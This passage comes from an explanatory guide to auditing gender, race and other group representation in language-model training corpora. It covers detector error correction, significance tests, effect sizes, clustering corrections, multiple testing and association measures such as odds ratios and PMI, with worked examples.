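The error rates have to come from hand-labelled documents. Checking only the detector's hits would reveal false hits but not misses, so the auditor also needs to label documents the detector didn't flag. Small groups require a lot of labelling, because 1,000 random documents would contain only about ten mentions of a group with a 1% share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the labelling between positive and negative cases that narrows the margin of error.

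The correction depends on accurate error rates for each group. If the auditor used an average sensitivity of 75% for both groups in the earlier example, the corrected shares would be 12% and 8%, and the false skew would remain. Separate rates of 90% and 60% would bring both shares back to 10%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this mistake in comparisons between models. It also shows that errors in the rates have more effect when the detector is weak, because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. In the 38% example this divisor is 0.65, so the correction makes the margin of error about one and a half times as large, even if the rates are known exactly. With a divisor of 0.2, the margin would be five times as large.

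The rates must also refer to the same unit as the share, as *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that carry out transactions, points out. Suppose a detector finds 70% of individual sentences that mention a group. If its misses are independent, it will find at least one mention in 97% of documents with three such sentences, so a correction that used 70% for documents would overstate the group's share. In one batch from the same study, the automated check flagged nothing, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 faults. The formula could not recover these faults because it only rescales what a detector has found. An audit that finds no mentions of a small group therefore does not show that the group is absent.

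### People the words do not identify

Some misses can't be corrected because the text doesn't say which group a person belongs to. Writers often leave the default group unmarked, as the Llama 2 counts of "male" and "female" suggested. *Marked Personas* (2023) cites work going back to 1982 on the same habit with race in American texts. A novel about a white man, for example, may never call him white. Often a human annotator couldn't tell either, so hand-labelling would not reveal how many white people the detector had missed.

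This makes raw counts of racial terms a poor guide to how many people of each race a corpus describes. In the Llama 2 corpus, the five most common terms for sexual orientation all referred to LGBTQ+ people, partly because Meta removed the term "straight". These counts probably reflect how often writers mention sexual orientation, and whose they mention. They are not evidence that the corpus contains few heterosexual characters. Wagner and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from people whose group was already known, but their lists cover only notable people.

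Non-binary people are difficult to count. A search for "they" finds some of them, but also every ordinary plural. In the Llama 2 corpus, "they" and its other forms appeared in 86% of the documents with a gender pronoun, but this figure can't be used to estimate how many documents mention non-binary people. Newer pronouns such as "xe" are unambiguous but rare. Among 10.3 million websites, Lucy and colleagues found only about 21 whose "about" pages used them more than any other pronouns. HolisticBias includes descriptors for non-binary people but lacks nouns such as "enby", an informal word for a non-binary person. Muller and colleagues put words like "person" in an "unspecified" class, which combines non-binary people with men and women whose gender the text doesn't state.

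### Other languages

Translating an English word list into other languages is difficult. Muller and colleagues started with about ten common nouns for each of three classes (masculine, feminine and unspecified), such as "father", "woman" and "parent", and had native speakers translate them into 54 other languages. Some words are ambiguous, such as the Spanish *padres*, which can mean either "fathers" (masculine) or "parents" (unspecified). Estonian nouns take so many endings that the Estonian list is about seven times as long as the average. In languages such as Zulu, which build long words out of many parts, the program can miss a noun inside a longer word. On average, about 10% to 13% of the texts contained any word on the list. The share was highest for Vietnamese, at 46%, and was about 2% for Korean. Differences between languages may therefore reflect how well each list finds these nouns,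 as well as the content of the texts.

Descriptors such as "disabled" add another difficulty, because in many languages an adjective changes form to match the noun it describes. *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023) therefore extends HolisticBias by translating whole sentences.

In Spanish, every noun has a grammatical gender, including the words for tables and chairs, so a program can't measure the representation of men and women just by counting masculine and feminine words. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) instead uses OpenAI language models to annotate each sentence. Given a single prompt with several worked examples, the model lists the nouns and pronouns in the sentence, marks whether each refers to a person, and gives its grammatical gender. The method excludes articles and adjectives, because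 including them would count the same person twice, and surnames, because they carry no gender in Spanish. The result is the ratio of masculine to feminine words that refer to people.

This ratio still depends on a judgement about the masculine plural, which Spanish traditionally uses for mixed groups. Derner and colleagues count *doctores* as male even when some of the doctors may be women. They argue that naming both genders is now the preferred form, so the generic masculine itself under-represents women. Muller and colleagues, by contrast, list *abuelos* ("grandfathers" or "grandparents") as both masculine and unspecified. In the four datasets Derner and colleagues tested, the ratio was between 4:1 and 6:1 in Spanish. In English translations of the same texts, measured with a list of English words, it was between 1:1 and 3.5:1. The people in the texts were the same, so the difference must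 come from the languages and the methods. Auditors should therefore not use such ratios to rank corpora in different languages.

### Identifying authors

Descriptors don't show who wrote a document, so Lucy and colleagues used "about" pages. They searched 24 snapshots of Common Crawl for English-language sites with a page whose address contained "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio". They paired each of these pages with a random page from the same site, as a sample of the site's text.

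Lucy and colleagues then extracted three kinds of information about the creator. When the address did not show whether a site belonged to an individual or an organisation, they used a classifier based on clues such as the proportion of "I" and "we" and the number of people named. For individuals, they used another classifier to identify roles that people claimed for themselves, as in "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother". A plain word search would also have picked up the roles of other people on the page, such as customers. They trained the role classifier on 1,000 sentences that they had labelled by hand. It had an F1 score of about 0.90 and found roles on 78% of individuals' pages.

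For location, a program matched place names to a geographical database, using the surrounding words to tell Alexandria in Virginia from Alexandria in Egypt. Each site got the country that its "about" page mentioned most often. This method assigned a country to 63% of the sites, compared with about 10% from web addresses that end in a country code such as ".uk". After checking 200 pages by hand, Lucy and colleagues estimated that 91% of the country labels were correct.

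The method relies on what people choose to reveal, so it misses sites without an "about" page and creators who leave out their role or place. It also attributes all of a site's text to the site's creator, including guest articles and readers' comments. Because it does not infer race or gender, the method can show which occupations and regions a corpus's text comes from, but not what share of the text women or Black people wrote.

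## Is a difference in counts more than chance, and is it large?

The invented corpus has 6,000 documents about men and 4,000 about women. If an auditor drew them at random from a much larger collection, that collection might be evenly split and the auditor have drawn too many documents about men by chance. A statistical test shows how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. Judging whether the gap is big enough to matter requires a separate measure. The tests assume the counts are correct, so the auditor has to deal with detection errors first.

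### Testing shares against a reference

A test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that men and women have equal shares of the larger collection. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from equal as the observed one, if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, warns against the common mistake of reading the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The p-value can't be that probability because its calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true.

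With two groups, the auditor can calculate p exactly. If women's share in the reference distribution is q, the probability that exactly k of n documents are about women is

P(k) = [n! / (k! × (n − k)!)] × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k)

The exact binomial test adds up the probabilities of every outcome at least as extreme as the observed one. Suppose an auditor finds ten documents about surgeons, two of them about women. If the hypothesis is that women and men have equal shares, p is 0.11, so chance is a reasonable explanation. With four women in 20 documents, the share is the same, but p falls to 0.012. The exact test works for samples of any size and is the best choice for small ones.

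The chi-squared goodness-of-fit test can handle any number of groups. It compares the observed number of documents about each group, O, with the number E that the reference implies:

χ² = sum over groups of (O − E)² / E

For the invented corpus, equal shares imply 5,000 documents about each gender. Each group's actual count differs from this by 1,000, so each contributes 1,000² / 5,000 = 200, and χ² is 400. With two groups, any value above 3.84 has a p-value below 0.05. With four groups the threshold rises to 7.81, because there are more ways for a gap to arise by chance. To test against census or workforce shares, the auditor changes only the expected counts.

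The chi-squared test relies on an approximation that becomes poor when the expected count for any group is below about five. A group with a 0.1% reference share therefore requires a sample of at least 5,000 documents. The test also requires each document to belong to exactly one group. Meta's figures for pronouns in its Llama 2 corpus do not meet this condition, since some documents contained both "he" and "she". An auditor could instead apply the binomial test to the documents that contain only "he" or only "she". With several groups, a significant result shows that at least one share differs from the reference but not which one, so the auditor also has to check how much each group contributes to the chi-squared statistic.

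### How large is the gap?

If the shares stay the same, χ² grows in proportion to the number of documents, N. Cohen's w, an effect size defined as the square root of χ² / N, removes this dependence. The table gives w and total variation distance for three samples.

| Documents | Women's share | 95% confidence interval | χ² | p | Cohen's w | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
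| 100 | 40% | 30.4% to 49.6% | 4 | 0.046 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 40% | 39.0% to 41.0% | 400 | below 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10,000,000 | 49.9% | 49.87% to 49.93% | 40 | below 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The skew in the sample of 100 documents is barely significant, although it is a hundred times as large as the skew in the sample of ten million. The exact binomial test gives a p-value of 0.057 for the same 100 documents, so whether the skew counts as significant depends on which of two respectable tests the auditor picks. In the ten million documents, women are a tenth of a percentage point short of an equal share. The test decisively rejects equality there, though hardly anyone would think a skew that small is worth correcting.

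Auditors should therefore judge a difference by its effect size and confidence interval (the range of true shares reasonably compatible with the sample), because a p-value doesn't show how large the difference could be. The interval in the first row includes both a severe skew and almost none, while the interval in the last row rules out any gap of practical importance.

With two groups and equal reference shares, w is the difference between the observed shares, here 60% minus 40%, or 0.2. Cohen suggested treating 0.1 as small, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large, but he meant these labels for behavioural research, and they have no established relation to what a language model learns from its corpus. It is more informative to report that women appear in two thirds as many documents as men.

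With unequal reference shares, w is harder to interpret because it can exceed 1. Ben-Shachar, Patil and colleagues (2023), in *Phi, Fei, Fo, Fum*, give an example in which two categories have expected shares of 35% and 65% and observed shares of 90% and 10%. There, w is 1.15. They propose another measure, Fei, which divides χ² by the largest value it could take:

Fei = square root of [χ² / (N × (1/m − 1))]

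Here m is the smallest expected share. Fei lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0.85 in their example. It reaches 1 only when every observation falls in the category with the smallest expected share.

That scaling can hide skews when one group is very small. Suppose the reference shares are 49.75% for men, 49.75% for women and 0.5% for non-binary people, and the observed shares are 59.75%, 39.75% and 0.5%. Cohen's w is still 0.2 and the total variation distance is still 0.1, but Fei is only 0.014, because it is scaled by the skew of a corpus entirely about non-binary people. Total variation distance is easier to explain, and the auditor can report each group's representation ratio beside it.

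### Comparing two corpora, and comparing ages

The chi-squared test of homogeneity compares two corpora. Its null hypothesis is that both come from sources with the same shares, whatever those shares are, so the expected counts are based on the pooled data. If a second corpus has 5,500 documents about men and 4,500 about women, the pooled share of men is 57.5%. The expected counts in each corpus are then 5,750 documents about men and 4,250 about women, and χ² is 51. Women's share is five percentage points higher in the second corpus, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 6.4 points.

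An auditor should also use this kind of comparison when the reference is itself a sample, such as a survey of 500 surgeons, because the goodness-of-fit test treats the reference as exact and would overstate the evidence. The two collections must not share documents. To find out whether a quality filter changed women's share, for example, the auditor should compare the documents the filter kept with the ones it removed, rather than with the original corpus.

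Ages need a different treatment because they have an order. An auditor could sort people into age bands and use chi-squared, but the test would then treat a surplus of people in their thirties at the expense of people in their twenties just like a surplus at the expense of people in their eighties. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works with cumulative shares instead. If F₁(x) is the share of people in the corpus aged x or younger, and F₂(x) is the same share in the reference distribution, the test statistic is the largest gap between them at any age:

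D = maximum over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

For a large sample of n people, the 5% threshold is about 1.36 divided by the square root of n. This is 0.136 for 100 people and 0.0136 for 10,000, so here too a big enough sample makes a trivial gap significant. The threshold assumes that ages vary continuously, so when a corpus gives them in whole years, the test finds significant differences somewhat too rarely.

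D shows how many people are out of place but not by how many years. The Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two cumulative curves, combines both. Suppose half the people in a reference population are 30 and half are 60. If a corpus has 60% aged 30 and 40% aged 60, D is 0.1 and the Wasserstein distance is three years, because a tenth of the people would have to change age by 30 years. If the corpus instead matches the reference except that a tenth of the people are 61 rather than 60, D is still 0.1, but the Wasserstein distance is about five weeks. An auditor concerned about the portrayal of old people would want to distinguish these cases.

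A permutation test can give a p-value for the Wasserstein distance between two corpora, or for almost any other measure of difference. The auditor pools the documents from both corpora, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measures the difference between the groups. After 9,999 such shuffles, the auditor counts those that gave a difference at least as large as the one between the original corpora, adds one, and divides by 10,000 to get the p-value. Shuffling requires two sets of documents, so to test a single corpus against fixed shares, the auditor can instead simulate samples from the reference distribution.

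### Words in the same document

All these tests assume independent observations, but words in the same document are not independent. Suppose an auditor counts 2,000 gendered pronouns in 100 documents and finds 1,080 male and 920 female ones. A test against equal shares gives a χ² of 12.8 and a p-value of about 0.0003. But once a biography has introduced a man, nearly all of its later pronouns will be "he", so they add little information.

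The design effect measures how much this repetition inflates the statistic:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of pronouns per document and ρ is the within-document correlation. If ρ is 0, two pronouns from the same document are no more alike than two from different documents, and if ρ is 1, each document uses pronouns of only one gender. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish.

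With 20 pronouns per document and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5. Dividing 12.8 by 10.5 gives a corrected statistic of 1.2 and a p-value of about 0.27, so the apparent skew towards men could easily be chance. The 2,000 pronouns carry about as much information as 190 independent ones, and the 95% interval for the male share widens from 52–56% to 47–61%.

The answer depends heavily on ρ, which the auditor has to estimate from the documents. If ρ were 0.1, the corrected statistic would be 4.4 and p would be about 0.04. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies the same idea to test questions that share a passage of text. It compares the correction to a sliding scale between counting every observation separately and counting each cluster, here a document, as one observation.

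Even a slight correlation between observations within a document matters when documents are long. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that a correlation of 0.01 within clusters makes the standard error, and hence the margin of error, about 1.4 times as large with 100 observations per cluster and 3.3 times as large with 1,000. A novel can easily contain 1,000 gendered pronouns.

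*On Chi-Squared Tests for Multiway Contingency Tables* (Rao and Scott, 1984) showed how to correct chi-squared tests with design effects, and standard statistical software now includes the method. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, for example, can test a single set of shares against equal or specified proportions. But different corrections can disagree. *Adjusted Chi-Square Statistics* (Reed, 2004) applied five of them to invented records of diabetes patients, grouped by doctor. The uncorrected statistic was 11.77, with a p-value of 0.0007. Although the correlation was only 0.09, three corrections reduced the statistic to between 3.5 and 3.8, just short of significance. The two Rao–Scott versions gave 4.22, which is significant, and 1.16, which is far from significant.

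Linguists debated this problem long before anyone audited language models' training data. In *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, Kilgarriff (2005) took 820 long texts from the British National Corpus, a collection of British English, and randomly split them into two halves. The halves differed only by chance, yet chi-squared tests showed significant differences for many words. The term he calculated for each word would have averaged 0.5 if words were independent, but it averaged 18.76 for the ten most frequent words. He concluded that the null hypothesis is always false, because people never choose words at random, and that a test with enough data will always reject it.

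Koplenig disputes this reasoning because a test requires only that the researcher sample at random from the population, not that people choose their words at random. However, he agrees with Kilgarriff that in huge samples even tiny differences become statistically significant.

In *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016) repeatedly divided 400 fiction texts at random into two sets and tested 3,302 words for differences in frequency. A sound test should give a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of such divisions, below 0.1 in 10%, and so on. The chi-squared test departed from this pattern for 57.6% of the words. Two tests that treat each text as one observation did so for only 3.6%, all of them infrequent words or words concentrated in a few texts. When the researchers randomly divided individual words instead of whole texts, chi-squared no longer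 produced too many small p-values. The excess small p-values therefore came from treating words in the same text as independent, which an auditor can avoid, and not from a general failure of significance tests on language.

One example shows how badly word counts can mislead. In 409 fiction texts, men used the name "Matilda" 408 times and women 169 times, and a chi-squared test gave a p-value below 0.0001. But all 408 of the men's uses came from a single text. A test that took this into account gave a p-value of 0.78.

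### Resampling whole documents

That test was a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. To put an interval around women's share of pronouns in 100 documents, the auditor draws 100 documents at random from those 100, returning each one before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor calculates women's share in this new sample and repeats the process, perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because each document is drawn whole, with all of its pronouns, the auditor doesn't need to estimate ρ separately, and the method works even when documents differ greatly in length.

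An auditor can also reduce each document to a single number, such as the female share of its pronouns, and test those numbers. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) did the equivalent for model responses in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They inserted the names of politicians, countries and companies into identical sentences and recorded how the names changed the models' judgements, which produced about 1.9 billion data points. Before testing, they averaged the results for each name, so a comparison between politicians uses at most 984 observations.

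Elbouanani and colleagues also report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Female politicians received more favourable judgements than male ones, with a d of 0.99. Newer models in the Qwen family showed more bias than older ones of the same size, but with a d of only 0.05, which is negligible on the scale they use. Both comparisons had p-values below 0.01, so a reader who saw only the p-values would think the two findings equally important.

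Small effects are also the most likely to lose significance when an auditor accounts for dependence between observations. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested how models answered 116 survey questions on behalf of up to 2,700 fictitious people. When the study accounted for answers that shared a question or a person, the large effects remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not.

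Averaging by document changes what the auditor measures, because a short news item then counts as much as a long biography. A bootstrap works for either the average across documents or the pooled pronoun counts, so the auditor can choose whichever fits the question.

Documents that are not duplicates may still depend on one another, since articles from one website share writers and subjects. If that dependence is strong, the auditor should resample whole websites. This can leave few units for a small group. For example, a thousand documents about a minority religion might come from a dozen sites. According to *GYROval*, the usual corrections need roughly 50 clusters, which here are websites. With 11 to 20, the false alarm rate of a test meant to have a 5% rate is 8% to 12%.

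### Many tests at once

An audit of 22 groups in ten parts of a corpus involves 220 tests. Even if none of the groups were skewed, about 11 of those tests would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance. An auditor who published only those 11 results could make a balanced corpus look badly biased.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 220 tests, a p-value must be below about 0.0002. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less, but it misses many real skews. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer. It compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni limit, relaxes the limit slightly for each one after that, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false alarms but keeps them, on average, to at most 5% of the flagged results. It finds the largest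 p-value within its limit and flags that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

The table applies all three to six invented p-values.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
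| 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Five of the six results are significant without a correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg, two with Holm and one with Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg seems sensible for a broad search that will be followed by closer checks. Holm suits an audit that will be used to publicly accuse a developer of neglecting particular groups.

The correction has to cover every test the auditor ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, enforces this by including all comparisons, not just those a user might want to report. In an audit, that would include tests on word lists the auditor tried and abandoned.

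Correcting for multiple tests does not account for dependence between words. Gries (2010), in *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation*, answers Kilgarriff by citing published evidence that p-values sometimes behave exactly as expected after such a correction. But when Lijffijt and colleagues compared fiction by men and women, more than 50 common words remained significant under chi-squared after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, though not under the bootstrap. One was "him", which women used 5,087 times per million words and men 4,752 times. The bootstrap did confirm differences for "she", which women used 19,609 times per million words and men 7,948 times, and for "he", which men used only 11% more often than women. The difference for "she" is plainly large, but treating the difference for "he" as important would need some argument.

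### Small groups and claims of balance

For a small group, the risk is that a test will miss a real skew. A test's power is the probability that it will detect a skew of a given size. For 80% power to detect that a group has only half its reference share, an auditor needs about 30 documents if the reference share is 50%, about 2,600 if it is 1%, and about 260,000 if it is 0.01%. These figures assume that the documents are independent. If they aren't, and the design effect is three, the auditor needs three times as many.

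Failing to find a skew can be weak evidence that there is none. If a group appears in 1% of the documents in a collection, a random sample of 100 documents has a 37% chance of never mentioning it. A sample of that size with no mentions is compatible with any share up to about 3%.

The usual formula for confidence intervals is also unreliable for small samples, because it relies on the normal distribution. If two of ten surgeons are women, it gives a range of −5% to 45% for the share of women, even though a share can't be negative. The exact binomial interval is 3% to 56%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the usual formula, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), with fewer than a few hundred data points. The same advice makes sense for an audit that finds only a few dozen documents about a group.

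To show that a corpus is balanced, a developer needs more than a test that finds no significant difference. In a sample of 100 documents with 48 about women, χ² is only 0.16, but the true share could be well below 45%. According to documentation from the R Project, which maintains a statistical programming language, a claim of no effect also requires deciding which values are close enough to zero to ignore.

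An equivalence test builds in that judgement. Before looking at the data, the auditor sets a margin, such as two percentage points either side of an equal share. The null hypothesis is that the skew is at least that large, so the auditor needs evidence to claim balance. At the usual 5% level, the corpus passes if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The sample of 100 fails because its interval runs from about 40% to 56%. The ten million documents in which women had 49.9% pass easily, even though the chi-squared test found a significant difference. The two results are compatible because the share is almost certainly very near 50% but not exactly 50%.

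The width of the margin is a judgement about how much skew is tolerable, so the auditor has to defend it, as they do the choice of reference. A margin in percentage points would be useless for small groups. If a group's reference share is 0.5%, a two-point margin would pass a corpus that never mentions the group. A ratio works better, such as requiring the observed share to be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the reference share.

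### When the auditor has counted everything

The indexes and counting tools described earlier sometimes let an auditor count every document in a corpus instead of drawing a sample. Koplenig notes that a significance test is unnecessary once a researcher has surveyed the whole population. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about data that cover all 50 American states, where the difference in averages between two sets of states is known exactly and its standard error should be zero.

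If women appear in 40% of the documents in a complete corpus, their share is 40%, apart from detection errors. A significance test can't make that figure more certain, because its p-value only accounts for chance in sampling, and the auditor didn't take a sample. The auditor still has to decide whether the gap from the reference is large.

When a sample covers much of the corpus, the auditor can multiply the usual standard error by the square root of 1 − f, where f is the fraction of documents sampled. For a sample of 9,000 out of 10,000 documents, this shrinks the margin of error to about a third of its usual size. The correction makes no practical difference for a sample of 100,000 out of a billion.

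Researchers who report ordinary standard errors for complete data treat the data as a random draw from an imaginary larger population. Abadie and colleagues call this population a superpopulation, and they advise researchers to decide what they want to know before choosing a method. An auditor who wants to describe the text that a particular model trained on doesn't need a superpopulation. An auditor who wants to know whether web crawls in general under-represent women does need to generalise, but the developer did not choose the corpus at random from all possible crawls.

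A complete count can also leave uncertainty about causes. Suppose a news site adopted a policy of writing about more women, and an auditor has every article from before and after. The auditor can calculate exactly how much women's share of the coverage changed, but can't know what the site would have published without the policy, so the policy's effect remains uncertain.

The number of documents in a single corpus is a poor guide to how strongly it supports a claim about future crawls, because documents from the same crawl share its starting addresses, its link-following rules and the events of that month. An auditor would need to measure how much women's share varies between crawls, and ten crawls would provide at most ten independent observations, however many documents they contained.

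## How can an audit test what each group is associated with?

To find an association skew, an auditor needs a table with a row for each group and a column for each value of an attribute, such as whether the document mentions a surgeon. Testing each group's share of the corpus can't reveal this skew, because the invented corpus could have 5,000 documents about each gender and still link surgery to men.

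### Several measures of one table

The original invented corpus, with 6,000 documents about men and 4,000 about women, gives this table:

| | Surgeon | No surgeon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 800 | 5,200 | 6,000 |
| Women | 200 | 3,800 | 4,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The null hypothesis is independence, meaning that a document's gender has no bearing on whether it mentions a surgeon. The expected count for each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the number of documents. For women and surgeons, that is 4,000 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 400. Every cell is 200 away from its expected count, so

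χ² = 200²/600 + 200²/400 + 200²/5,400 + 200²/3,600 ≈ 185

The threshold is again 3.84, so chance is not a plausible explanation if the documents are independent. In the evenly split corpus, which has the same 800 and 200 surgeon documents, χ² is 400, although a test of the totals alone gives zero.

Phi, which measures the strength of the link, is 0.14 here. It is the counterpart of Cohen's w for a two-by-two table.

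The odds ratio compares the odds of a surgeon appearing in each group's documents:

odds ratio = (800 / 5,200) / (200 / 3,800) ≈ 2.9

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association. The 95% confidence interval is 2.5 to 3.4. To calculate the interval, the auditor takes the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(1/800 + 1/200 + 1/5,200 + 1/3,800), and exponentiates the two results. Readers often mistake the odds ratio for the ratio of probabilities, which here is 13.3% / 5%, or 2.7.

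Pointwise mutual information (PMI) gives each group its own score:

PMI = log₂ [P(group and attribute) / (P(group) × P(attribute))]

Documents about women that mention a surgeon make up 2% of the corpus. They would make up 4% if mentions of surgeons were independent of gender, so the PMI of surgeon with women is log₂ 0.5 = −1. For men the figures are 8% and 6%, which gives a PMI of 0.42. Documents about women therefore mention a surgeon half as often as independence would imply, and documents about men do so a third more often.

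The table shows how changing the corpus affects each measure. The bottom row is the total variation distance between the gender shares of the surgeon documents and equal shares.

| | Invented corpus | Ten times as many documents of every kind | Surgeons ten times rarer | Twice as many documents about women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | 185 | 1,852 | 17 | 304 |
| Phi | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
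| Odds ratio | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| PMI with women | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.78 |
| PMI with men | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Distance from equal shares | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.17 |

χ² mostly reflects the amount of evidence. Phi does not depend on the size of the corpus, but it is small for any rare occupation. Even if all 1,000 surgeon documents were about men, phi would be only 0.27, so it is a poor way to rank occupations that differ in frequency. PMI depends on each group's share of the corpus, as *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* (2022) explains. Only the odds ratio stays the same when the developer doubles the documents about women, which makes it the best measure for separating association skew from representation skew.

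Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, subtract one group's PMI with an attribute from the other group's. The difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the attribute's probabilities near each group, and for rare attributes it is close to the logarithm of the odds ratio. In English Wikipedia, they found "nurse" 3.7 times as likely to appear near female words as near male ones. An auditor can also keep the group fixed and compare two attributes. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, use pairs of opposites such as "lazy" and "diligent". For example, they take the difference between the PMI of "Italy" with one word and its PMI with the other.

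### Rare words

PMI does not account for how much evidence there is. In the invented corpus, a word that occurs in only one document, about a woman, has a PMI with women of log₂ (1 / 0.4), or 1.3, and so does a word that occurs in 1,000 documents, all about women. No word can score higher, so a list of the words most associated with women would fill up with words that occur once or twice. *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence* (2013) tries to correct this weakness.

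The problem is worse for small groups. When a group appears in 1% of documents, a word found in only one document has a PMI of 6.6 if that document happens to mention the group. A word that never occurs with the group has a PMI of minus infinity.

Church and Hanks dealt with this in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1990) by ignoring pairs of words that occurred together five times or fewer. Yahia and colleagues add one to each count, which prevents infinite scores. *Dirichlet-Smoothed Word Embeddings for Low-Resource Settings* (2020) describes a discount that would cut the PMI of the single-document word to a quarter of its value and leave that of the 1,000-document word almost unchanged. Normalised PMI divides PMI by −log₂ P(group and attribute), so it ranges from −1 to 1. The single-document word then scores 0.10 and the 1,000-document word 0.40.

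*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) offers a more principled solution. It compares the words Democrats and Republicans used in United States Senate speeches about abortion. Subtracting one party's word frequencies from the other's put common words such as "to" and "the" at the top of the list. Ratios favoured rare words instead. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, but for "April" they were 7.4 times. Deleting common words would not have solved the problem, and it would have removed "her", which matters in a debate about abortion. Setting a minimum count helps little, because the list then fills with words just above the minimum.

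Their method adds imaginary occurrences of each word to both sides, in proportion to how common the word is in a background corpus. This is called a prior, and it pulls the estimate towards no difference unless the evidence is strong. The log-odds ratio becomes

δ = log [(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − log [(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

Here y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in text about each group, n₁ and n₂ are the total words in that text, α is the number of imaginary occurrences added to each side, and α₀ is the total for all words. Dividing δ by its approximate standard error gives a z-score:

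z = δ / √[1 / (y₁ + α) + 1 / (y₂ + α)]

Suppose an auditor has a million words about women and a million about men, and adds 100,000 imaginary words to each.

| Word | Count for women | Count for men | Plain odds ratio | Odds ratio with prior | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 3 | 0 | Infinite | 21 | 1.2 |
| Common word | 300 | 100 | 3 | 2.7 | 9.2 |

The rare word still has the larger odds ratio, but its z-score is below the usual cutoff of 1.96, while the common word's is far above it. When Monroe and colleagues ranked words by z-score, the lists reflected the actual dispute, with Republicans talking about babies and Democrats talking about women and their right to choose.

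A z-score grows with the size of the corpus, as χ² does, so an auditor should rank words by z but also report the odds ratio. The usual correction for dependence within documents also applies, as does the one for multiple tests, since testing a vocabulary can involve many thousands of them.

### One score for many occupations

An auditor may want to summarise hundreds of occupations in one number. The stereotypical association score in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* does this in four steps:

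1. Select the texts that mention an occupation.
2. Count the words for each group in those texts and convert the counts to shares.
3. Calculate the total variation distance between these shares and a reference distribution, which is equal shares by default.
4. Repeat for every occupation and take the average.

In its example, a model's three sentences about mathematicians contain three male words and one female word. The shares are 75% and 25%, so the distance from equal shares is 0.25. With equal reference shares, the highest possible score is 0.5 for two groups and two thirds for three. The score was designed for model responses, but *How far can bias go?* also applies it to a training corpus.

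Despite its name, the score does not show whether an association matches a stereotype. If 80% of surgeons in a corpus are men and 80% of nurses are women, the average is 0.3. It would also be 0.3 if 80% of surgeons were women and 80% of nurses were men.

The score also mixes a group's associations with its overall share of the corpus. In a corpus where 60% of documents are about men and no occupation is linked to gender, every occupation would score 0.1. An occupation linked to women could score zero, because the link would cancel out women's smaller share of the corpus. *How far can bias go?* gives this explanation for the low scores of typically female sectors in its corpus. An auditor can avoid the problem by using the groups' overall shares of the corpus as the reference. In the invented surgeon example, the distance then falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

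Chance always raises the score, because a distance can't be negative. An occupation with no real skew would have an average distance of about 0.19 if the auditor found only four documents about it, and about 0.04 with 100. Averaging over many rare occupations would therefore make a balanced corpus look stereotyped.

The choice of occupations also affects the score. The list in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* includes "congressman", "waitress" and "nun", which are gendered by definition. Removing such words and publishing each occupation's shares next to the average would let readers see how each remaining occupation contributes to the score.

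### Co-occurrence and description

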